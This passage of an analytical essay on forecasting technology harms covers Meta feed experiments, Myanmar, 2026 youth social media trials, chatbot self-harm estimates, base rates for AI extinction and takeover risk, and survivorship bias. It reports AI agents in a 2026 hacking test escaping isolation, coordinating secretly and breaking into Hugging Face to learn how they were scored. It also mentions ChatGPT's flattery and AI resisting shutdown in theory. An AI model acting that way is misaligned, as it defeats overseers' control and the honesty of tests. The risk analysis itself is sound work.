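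Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* also covers experiments that changed what people saw on Meta's platforms. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation didn't measurably change. Another experiment cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and a third removed reshared posts. Neither measurably changed people's political attitudes.

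These results are evidence that altering one adult's feed for three months does not change their politics. Like the mental health trials, they don't measure the effect of changing the whole country's feed, which nobody could randomise. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues added in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the study may have contained less misinformation than usual.

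In a later experiment, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people fewer posts that expressed contempt for opponents warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more had the opposite effect. Ranking can shift attitudes slightly when it changes how much people see of a specific kind of content.

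### Myanmar

Facebook spread very quickly through Myanmar after foreign operators began selling SIM cards for about $1.50 in 2014, down from hundreds of dollars. Many new users used the internet almost entirely through Facebook.

Facebook received early warnings about hate speech in Myanmar. According to Steve Stecklow's 2018 Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, the documentary-maker Aela Callan met a senior Facebook executive in November 2013 to discuss hate speech against Muslims. The researcher Matt Schissler warned employees of the danger in March 2014. That July, a false rape accusation against Muslim men spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In early 2015, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. That May, David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, warned staff at Facebook's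 headquarters that the platform could play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began killing and raping Rohingya civilians and burning their villages. The United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh within a year and that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative. It called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

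In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" there. The mission's written report, published later that year, was more careful. It described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and the company's response as "slow and ineffective". The mission called for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company couldn't supply data on hate speech in Myanmar. In November 2018, Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

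Nobody knows how many people would have died in Myanmar without Facebook. The army had driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, and very few people in Myanmar were online during the serious wave of violence in 2012. Soldiers carried out most of the killing in 2017. Military officers also ran fake accounts to spread propaganda, which could have reached many people even in a chronological feed. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's ranking actively amplified the hatred, but no experiment or natural experiment separates the effect of ranking from that of easy mass communication or weak moderation.

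Studies from other countries make it plausible that social media contributed to the violence in Myanmar. Braghieri and colleagues cite research that used the spread of the Russian network VK and of Twitter to show that social media increased hate crimes. Myanmar is good evidence that a platform can make an existing conflict worse, and that a company can receive specific warnings for years without acting on them adequately. We can't use it to estimate how often either happens, since it is a single case and people study it because it ended so badly.

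### Trials and an age limit

In 2026, American courts began to reach verdicts on harm to young people. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law thousands of times, which led to a $375 million penalty. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026) and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

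In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it to treat young people. The judge's other measures included mandatory warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Later that month Meta ended a federal trial by agreeing to pay 48 states up to $18 billion and to change how its platforms work for teenagers.

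Most of the remaining cases have not reached a verdict. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two teenage plaintiffs, but Meta settled with both, as TikTok and YouTube already had. That left Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The first school district due for trial settled with every company.

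Jury awards and settlement payments in social media cases don't measure the harm. A jury decides whether a company is liable to one person, whose case a court chose from thousands, and a settlement includes no ruling on what caused the harm. The cases are more useful for a conditional forecast, which predicts what follows once a harm exists. For example, the first verdict came 15 years after paediatricians warned about "Facebook depression" in 2011.

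Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several. The figure shows that companies acted, but it doesn't measure mental health, and children can open new accounts or borrow a parent's. The online safety regulator has commissioned a study that will follow more than 4,000 children and parents for several years.

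The closest American evidence comes from school phone bans, which 21 states enforced in autumn 2025. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) used annual data on about 11,500 teenagers, and its preliminary results show no improvement in mental health from the bans. School bans don't cover evenings or weekends, but the results are a reason not to expect Australia's law to improve mental health quickly.

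### Chatbots and self-harm

If chatbots followed the path of social media, exposure would rise quickly and harm would become visible only years later. The best available test is the set of estimates by Mengesha and colleagues of conversations about suicide and self-harm. In these estimates, harmful conversations grew about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025 while exposure grew about threefold, so harmful conversations fell relative to exposure.

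Almost every step of the estimate relies on a proxy. The December 2025 figure is based on about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide, an assumption that 18% of them were American, and web traffic data used to scale up for rival chatbots. The result is 243 million weekly American users, about 70% of the total population, so the method probably double-counts people who use more than one chatbot.

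The evidence that harm per exposure fell comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and rival chatbots may not have improved as much. Suppose rivals handled a third of the estimated 12 million relevant conversations in 2025 and replied badly 60% of the time all year, as OpenAI's models did until July. Total harm would be about 5.1 million conversations, slightly more than double the 2.4 million estimated for 2024. Harm would still have grown more slowly than exposure, so the classification would not change.

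The "mitigating" classification is more vulnerable to errors in the tests themselves. Safeguards can weaken over long conversations, and many of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages. The simulation by Mengesha and colleagues allowed the harm figures to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. It gave "mitigating" a weight of only 59%, "unclassifiable" 32%, and "escalating" 10%.

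News reports are a poor measure of the harm from bad AI replies. Without duplicates and general warnings, the OECD's incident database contains reports of one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. Most bad replies don't lead to an injury, and journalists may never hear about those that do.

The average may also hide what is happening to teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent cases. In a 2025 survey, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, which are chatbots built for personal conversation, and 12% used them for emotional support. Character.AI, the largest such service, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Companions tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. If these products became more dangerous while ChatGPT became safer, the national estimate could still fall.

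### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the deactivation experiment with AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. These participants met more people in person, and their working hours didn't change significantly. Some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

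The blackout had no significant effect on emotional state, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is less harmful to users' emotional state than Facebook. The study's sample was a small fraction of the size of the Facebook experiment's, and if it measured emotional state about as precisely as loneliness, it would usually have missed an effect of 0.060. The loneliness result needs replication because participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks. Still, it suggests that a tool can displace human contact even when nobody designed it or uses it for that purpose.

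### How well the case fits AI

Part of the mechanism also applies to chatbots, because companies can train them on users' approval much as they rank a feed by engagement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people excessively, and partly blamed its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. MIT Technology Review's *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI* argues more broadly that unregulated AI could repeat the history of social media.

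Chatbots differ from social media mainly in that each chatbot talks with one person at a time. Facebook seems to have hurt students by showing them other people's social lives, which a chatbot doesn't do, so the 0.085 figure from the college study is a poor starting point for chatbots. A chatbot also can't start a riot by itself by spreading a rumour, because its replies don't go to a crowd of users, but people can use it to write propaganda for social media.

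Conversation with a chatbot may also influence people more than a feed does. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

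The covert result resembles the 2020 election experiments, in which background changes to what people saw made little difference. Those experiments produced nothing like the open result, and a forecaster who relied on social media's record would not have predicted it. But the two conditions differed in more than secrecy, because the covert chatbot also had to wait for the topic to arise. Social media is probably a better guide to AI that influences people in passing than to AI that tries to change their minds.

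Chatbots have also spread faster than social media did. The share of American adults on social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019 (American Economic Association, *How did the rollout of Facebook affect the mental health*). Chatbot use has grown by much of that amount in about three years.

Legal checks may arrive sooner for chatbots than they did for social media. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, which is why the plaintiffs in 2026 attacked design features such as infinite scroll. A chatbot's words, however, come from the company's own product. Families began suing Character.AI in 2024, and the company and Google agreed to settle several cases in January 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT appeared, so a forecast that chatbot makers would avoid serious legal trouble for 15 years would already be wrong.

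### Dates and victims

| Milestone | Adolescent mental health | Violence in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| First prominent warning | 2011, from the American Academy of Pediatrics | 2013, from Aela Callan to Facebook |
| Wide use | By 2009 among American teenagers | From 2014 |
| First measurement | 2016, in an abstention experiment on Danish adults; 2022 for students | None for the effect on violence |
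| First binding remedy | 2021, when platforms had to comply with Britain's code on children's data and design; 2025 for Australia's age limit | None known for the Rohingya |

Facebook removed the accounts of Myanmar's army chief and other military figures in August 2018, a year after the massacres began, and no law required it to.

The measured harm to mental health was greatest among students who were already vulnerable or felt left out, and possibly among young women using Instagram. Almost all the large experiments enrolled only adults, so the best data include few children, even though children are the focus of the court trials and the Australian law. The Rohingya suffered far more than any other group in this record, and many had little access to the platform where others called for their expulsion.

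## Past inventions as a guide to AI catastrophe

Credit scoring, predictive policing, facial recognition and social media have never threatened humanity's survival, so their records provide no base rate for a catastrophe on that scale. Some researchers have looked for one more widely in history, from inventions that humanity survived to animals that humans drove to extinction. Others think nothing in the past is similar enough to AI to provide a base rate.

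### Six reference classes for extinction

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) appears to be the first systematic attempt to forecast AI catastrophe from reference classes. It identifies six classes of event that the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, might belong to. For each class, it estimates how often the events led to extinction (or to a lesser failure that could stand in for it), how much of the available resources the newcomer took over, or both.

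| Reference class | Examples of the evidence | Chance of extinction or serious failure over 50 years | Share of resources, or chance of transforming the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | Large animals that died out after humans arrived | 0 to 67% | Almost 0 to 50% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks | 0 to 0.056% | No estimate |
| States and companies | Government spending, corporate assets | No estimate | 4.7% to 50% |
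| Earlier inventions | Technologies that might once have seemed deadly | 0.61% to 6.33% | 1.25% to 17.8% |
| Current AI | Reported incidents, automation of work | 0 to 0.104% | 34% to 69% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 58.5% | No estimate |

Combining the reference classes in different ways gives a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The chance that AI takes control of the resources people now control ranges from 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and offers both ranges as priors, or starting estimates to adjust. Some of the figures can't be right. For example, the average for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is lower than every estimate it averages.

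Part of the spread comes from the choice of averaging method, not from AI or history. A weighted average across the classes gives an extinction risk of about 4%. A geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to very small estimates, gives about 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower.

The rate for the species class also depends heavily on which species are treated as precedents for superhuman AI. About half of the world's species of large animals died out after humans reached them. If humans are the only species in the class, the rate is 50%. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and none of them seems to have wiped out another species, so dividing the human toll among all eight great ape species gives 6.25%. Dividing it among some 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

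In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of large animals died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. For Freitas-Groff, this is some reason to worry more about a sudden jump in AI's abilities than about a gradual rise, although it's only an analogy.

Known extinction threats give by far the lowest estimates, and Freitas-Groff thinks they are probably too low for AI. An AI system with a goal might look for survivors, which an asteroid can't do. The class also leaves out threats that nobody has managed to estimate. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observes that people who study extinction risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. The threats that are easy to analyse may happen to be mild, or fears may shrink once people understand a threat, in which case current estimates for AI are too high.

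The figures for control of resources are higher but harder to interpret. The evidence on states includes the fact that 99.9% of people are citizens of one, but many of those citizens can vote their government out. Freitas-Groff accepts that what a state controls is hard to separate from what its people control.

### Turning survival into a percentage

Superhuman AI fits most naturally into the class of inventions. Freitas-Groff identified the inventions in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions that an observer at the time might have feared would end humanity. None did, so the observed rate is zero, but that does not justify concluding that the next such invention carries no risk.

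The usual remedy is to begin with a prior that covers every possible rate and update it with the record. A prior called Beta(a, b) works like an imaginary record of a catastrophes and b escapes. Adding n real escapes and no real catastrophes gives

expected rate = a ÷ (a + b + n)

Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, known as the Jeffreys prior, so the expected rate is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of threatening inventions. With one count of about 81, the rate is 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.61%. A second count assumes that the share of past inventions that seemed threatening equals the share of today's emerging technologies that plausibly threaten extinction. That count is only about seven, which gives 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.25%. (The 6.33% in the table comes from a count slightly below seven.) The estimate therefore varies about tenfold depending on which inventions are counted as threatening.

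The choice of prior can change the result even more. The next table shows the same calculation with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and with an invented prior for someone who initially expects a rate of 1%.

| Prior | Expected rate before any evidence | After 7 escapes | After 81 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.25% | 0.61% |
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
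| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.125% | 0.012% |

Switching to the uniform prior nearly doubles the results, and switching to the sceptic's prior cuts them by a factor of 50. That second gap would remain the same even after a thousand more harmless inventions, because without an extinction to count, the numerator in each forecaster's fraction doesn't change.

One version of the calculation needs no prior. If each invention carries the same risk of catastrophe, the chance that n in a row cause none is (1 − risk)ⁿ. That chance falls below 1% when the risk is higher than 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 5.5% for 81 inventions. For seven inventions it is 48%, so seven without a catastrophe are just enough to rule out a 50% risk at the 1% level.

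Freitas-Groff treats the inventions estimate as closer to an upper bound than a best guess, because it starts from even odds and ignores other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. However, humans could only ever have observed a record of survival, since an extinction would have left no one to record it. The estimate for transforming the world is more reliable. Some inventions did transform it, so the numerator includes real events and the prior matters less.

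### The case against any reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject such forecasts as a basis for government decisions. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Coin tosses are almost identical, car accidents vary more, and a country's exit from the euro would be more unusual still, though it would resemble other failed negotiations in some ways. They consider extinction by AI far more unusual than any of these. In their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution don't help in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

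They allow one exception among threats to humanity, a giant asteroid impact. Nobody has seen one hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects small impacts to large ones. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable data or physical theory. Freitas-Groff tried a similar extrapolation from reported incidents in which AI systems had killed people, of which there were a few dozen at most and probably fewer than ten. Bell-shaped distributions gave no chance of an incident killing 8 billion people, while one with a heavier tail gave about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the distributions passed a test of fit to the data, and Freitas-Groff calls this reference class uninformative about extinction.

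Forecasters can still rely on judgement. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in other forecasting contests, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Even among the experts, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

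Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust on rare events. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability. A second does the same but never reports less than 1%, so their forecast for a one-in-a-million event is ten thousand times too high. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, and the penalty for those disagreements is tiny. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

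Those numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, almost none of them about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,100 questions would be enough under the logarithmic scoring rule. Testing people on rare events is therefore more practical than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their other objections still apply, since someone who is good at forecasting rare bank failures may have no insight into AI, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction that comes true.

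Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, and they expect restrictions to increase the risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their political argument is stronger. They think that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify doing so, and that a guess is a poor justification. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't make a low estimate of the risk any better founded than a high one.

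### How forecasts of AI have turned out

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful about forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were also too cautious, but less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

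Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but models had scored 94% by September.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if any estimates of extinction risk deserved weight, they were those of forecasting experts rather than AI experts. Todd's results weaken that advice, at least for questions about how fast AI will improve. The superforecasters' low figure for extinction may have rested partly on the same expectation of slow progress. But the missed forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a single burst of progress would make every cautious forecast wrong at once. Forecasters who underestimated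 revenue and test scores also did not necessarily underestimate danger.

### Reference class tennis

Freitas-Groff replies to the sceptics that rival reference classes are still informative when they disagree. Some are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows what a forecaster has to believe to reach a given number. Freitas-Groff finds that only one comparison, what humans did to large animals, supports a chance of extinction far into double digits. Someone who puts the risk at 80% must be relying on that comparison or on an argument about AI itself.

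The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is less patient with the practice, which he calls "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). His example is a dispute about AI that improves itself, in which one side or the other will be able to say afterwards that the right class was obvious. One person put the idea in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which supposedly have never come true. The economist Robin Hanson put it in the class of past jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have answered with the origin of life, which suggests that any forecast of continuity will greatly underestimate the change.

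Yudkowsky accepts the outside view where it has proved itself. Students who plan to finish an essay ten days early, but who finished their last three a day or two before the deadline, will probably finish this one just as late, because the essays are similar tasks. He sees self-improving AI as a different kind of case from past inventions, so he would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

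*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) had already suggested a way round this problem, which was to collect every prediction of an event that the forecaster called unprecedented and count how many came true. Another participant in the exchange objected that if a reference class isn't obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call the result an outside view. Hanson's count would be a useful warning against overconfidence, but it would mix religious prophecies with physicists' predictions of the atomic bomb, and a forecaster would still have to decide which of them AI resembles.

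Choosing a single analogy to suit a conclusion is even easier. AI sounds likely to turn on its makers if it is compared to a chimpanzee, which is charming when young and dangerous when grown, but unlikely to if it is compared to a golden retriever. Neither comparison is evidence about how AI systems behave. Critics accept such analogies as illustrations, but want arguments about risk to rest on details of the systems, or on a search for all the relevant cases rather than the most frightening ones.

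Giving up comparisons with past inventions is also a problem, because if an imagined future AI is powerful enough to be an exception to every precedent, no observation can count against the argument. A forecaster who rejects a reference class should be able to name the critical difference between AI and that class, and the evidence that would reveal it.

### Catastrophe from smaller harms

The records of credit scoring and the other technologies would matter after all if everyday harms could build up into a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI system abruptly causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and trust over time, until a shock that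 a healthy society would have absorbed causes a collapse with no recovery.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is everywhere. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

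The story supports the theory less well than it might, because losing power on three continents would be a severe shock for any society. It also depends on AI that can carry out such an attack, which is very different from AI that wrongly refuses loans. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic also showed that connected societies can recover from a global shock.

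*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that those harms will make one another much worse, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. The main support for the second claim is that a society can deal with only so much at once. Covid, for example, left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, the rich can buy protection from problems they might otherwise push governments to solve, and disinformation can prevent agreement on what the problem is.

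Suppose a health service can treat 1,000 emergency patients a day, and two crises each send it 800 a day. It could treat everyone if the crises came a year apart, but 600 people a day would go untreated if they came together. A forecaster who studied each crisis separately would predict no untreated patients. Multiplying exposure by harm per exposure fails in the same way when one harm changes how much damage another does.

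Bales describes three ways such a crisis could become permanent. A few people or states could gain enough power to hold on to it indefinitely. People could hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. Or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have defeated, in which case everyday harms would make a sudden catastrophe more likely. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to study, and deliberately sets aside the ways AI might help. The idea of a slow catastrophe dates back at least to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a description of one that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites.

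*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) combines the routes in a formula, which in words is

existential risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that its effects are permanent + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

The paper puts no numbers in the formula, and past technologies supply very few. Xinjiang is evidence that AI can help a state control a population, which is relevant to permanent loss without a catastrophe. Myanmar suggests that a technology can make an existing crisis worse. The 2020 election experiments offer some reassurance, because three months of large changes to people's feeds barely affected their politics. No case provides even a rough estimate of the chance that a whole society loses the ability to recover, which the formula requires.

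Social media may be a better guide to the early stages. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is acceptable, but over many conversations the chatbot learns which explanations the user likes and makes the alternatives harder to consider. A safety test that scores replies one at a time would miss this. Li and colleagues suspect that chatbots could reinforce beliefs more strongly than feeds, because they write for one person, can infer that person's fears and may remember them. They don't treat social media's record as proof, and call for studies that follow users over time. Even if those studies found harm, a forecaster would need evidence of the interactions that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe before predicting a collapse.

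### Catastrophe from a new capability

On the decisive route to catastrophe, the danger is an AI system that can defeat human efforts to stop it, so the record of everyday harm is almost no help in forecasting it. The usual argument is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. In the standard thought experiment, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the world for raw materials.

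Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI's capabilities alone will determine its effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will be set by how fast people and organisations change, which is slowly. This argument is more convincing for effects that depend on businesses adopting AI than for an attack by AI agents, which doesn't depend on adoption. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, which is close to Bales's concern with a society's capacity to respond.

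Such an attack has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

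The incident is an early case in a reference class made up only of AI systems that break through limits to complete a task. It fits the second premise of the decisive argument fairly well, because the agents apparently sought access in order to achieve something else. It was also far less serious than a catastrophe, and people could investigate it within weeks. A single incident can't show how a more capable system would behave, but it is more relevant to loss of control than anything in the history of credit scoring.

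Estimating a base rate would require knowing how many comparable tests passed without a break-in, and there seems to be no public count. The incident should probably count as one case rather than 700, since the agents were communicating with one another. With one event among n tests, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected rate of 1.5 ÷ (n + 1), and the uniform prior gives 2 ÷ (n + 2). These rates would be 1.5% and 2.0% for 100 tests, or 0.015% and 0.02% for 10,000. Now that there is an event to count, the choice between these priors matters much less than the number of tests.

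That would be a base rate for break-ins. To estimate a rate for catastrophes from it, forecasters would need to know how much rarer large failures of control are than small ones, as astronomers do for asteroids, and nobody yet knows that for AI.

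## How survival and selection distort the record

Nobody seems to have counted the AI tests in which no break-in occurred, and most records of technological harm have a similar gap. Researchers write about the technologies that went wrong, companies withdraw products, and many victims never complain. At least five effects of this kind can distort a forecast, not all in the same direction.

| Source of distortion | What is missing from the record | Usual effect on a forecast |
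|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases because they did harm | Technologies that caused little trouble | Too high |
| Studying only what lasted | Products that disappeared early | Too low, if harm is what ended them |
| Harms that someone prevented | The damage that inaction would have caused | Too low for systems without the same precautions |
| Harms that nobody reported | Private, slow or disputed harms | Totals too low, though trends can look too steep |
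| Catastrophes that leave no observers | Histories in which everyone died | Too low, if the effect is real |

### Choosing cases because they did harm

Credit scoring, predictive policing, facial recognition and social media are worth studying because all four did harm. But a set of technologies chosen for having done harm can't show how often new technologies do harm, because the rate within the set will be 100% whatever the true rate is.

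Even a large collection of accurate studies can overstate how often technologies cause harm. Suppose that 1,000 new technologies appear and 10% of them cause serious harm. Researchers study 80% of the harmful ones but only 10% of the harmless ones, because there is less to explain when nothing goes wrong. They have then studied 80 harmful technologies and 90 harmless ones, so about 47% of the technologies in their studies caused serious harm (80 ÷ 170).

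The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely researchers are to study a harmful technology than a harmless one:

odds of harm among studied technologies = true odds × (share of harmful ones studied ÷ share of harmless ones studied)

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 8, so the odds in the literature are 8 to 9, or about 47%. A forecaster has to work backwards from that 47% to the true rate, and the answer depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

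| How many times likelier researchers are to study a harmful technology | True rate if 47% of studied technologies are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 80 | 1% |

Every case in the European Environment Agency's 2001 book of case studies on early warnings was a warning that people had wrongly ignored. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reports that the book's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Readers can learn from the book how officials come to ignore warnings, but not how often warnings are right.

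Selecting a technology because of its harms introduces less bias into figures from within that technology. The Federal Trade Commission's error rates for credit files, for example, are still sound.

### Products that disappeared

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives an example of a survivorship effect. A researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since nobody who had died could have been in the group. If the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

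A survey of the AI products now on sale includes only survivors, like the group of centenarians. Suppose governments buy 100 scoring systems and 20 of them do serious harm. Within five years, officials drop half of the harmful systems and a tenth of the harmless ones. A researcher who surveys the remaining systems will find 10 harmful and 72 harmless, a rate of 12% instead of 20%.

The bias could also run the other way, making surviving systems look more harmful than the full set. A welfare system that wrongly stops payments may save its owner money and so outlast a fairer one. If officials drop systems only for reasons unrelated to harm, such as price, the survivors give an accurate rate of harm. Forecasters therefore need to know why products disappeared as well as how many did. The withdrawn policing products show that it can be hard to establish even whether a practice has ended.

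Evidence of some harms disappears along with the product. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Anyone who later looks for the pattern may have no model left to test.

### The year 2000 bug

When people heed a warning, the harm they prevent never enters the record. The best-known possible example is the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Organisations worldwide spent an estimated $500 billion on checks and repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that 80% of the failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted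 a service and 4% interrupted one significantly.

Those failures can't show how dangerous the bug was, because

recorded harm = harm without precautions × (1 − share prevented)

If the repairs prevented 99% of the harm, the bug would have done 100 times the recorded harm without them, but if they prevented only 10%, it would have done about 1.1 times as much.

The economist John Quiggin was one of the sceptics called "Pollyannas" in the 1990s, who thought organisations should repair in advance only the systems in which exact dates were critical, and fix other faults as they appeared. In *Y2K*, Quiggin points out that schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little to prepare also had few problems. Italy, for example, appointed a coordinator only in late 1998, and he had no office, staff or budget for several months. Analysts had also expected about 30% of failures to occur before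 2000, as programs began to handle future dates, but there were no serious incidents in 1999.

Defenders of the repairs reply that those who had not prepared still benefited from others' work. When Italy's coordinator checked with the main utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with their Italian suppliers without telling the government. The Conversation adds that software patches reached users worldwide, including those who had made no preparations of their own. Many countries also relied less on computers than the United States did, as Newsday notes, and engineers in Russia and Ukraine could run fossil-fuel power plants by hand.

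Comparing prepared countries with unprepared ones misses any protection that both groups shared, much as a trial that pays a few pupils to quit social media misses effects on the whole school.

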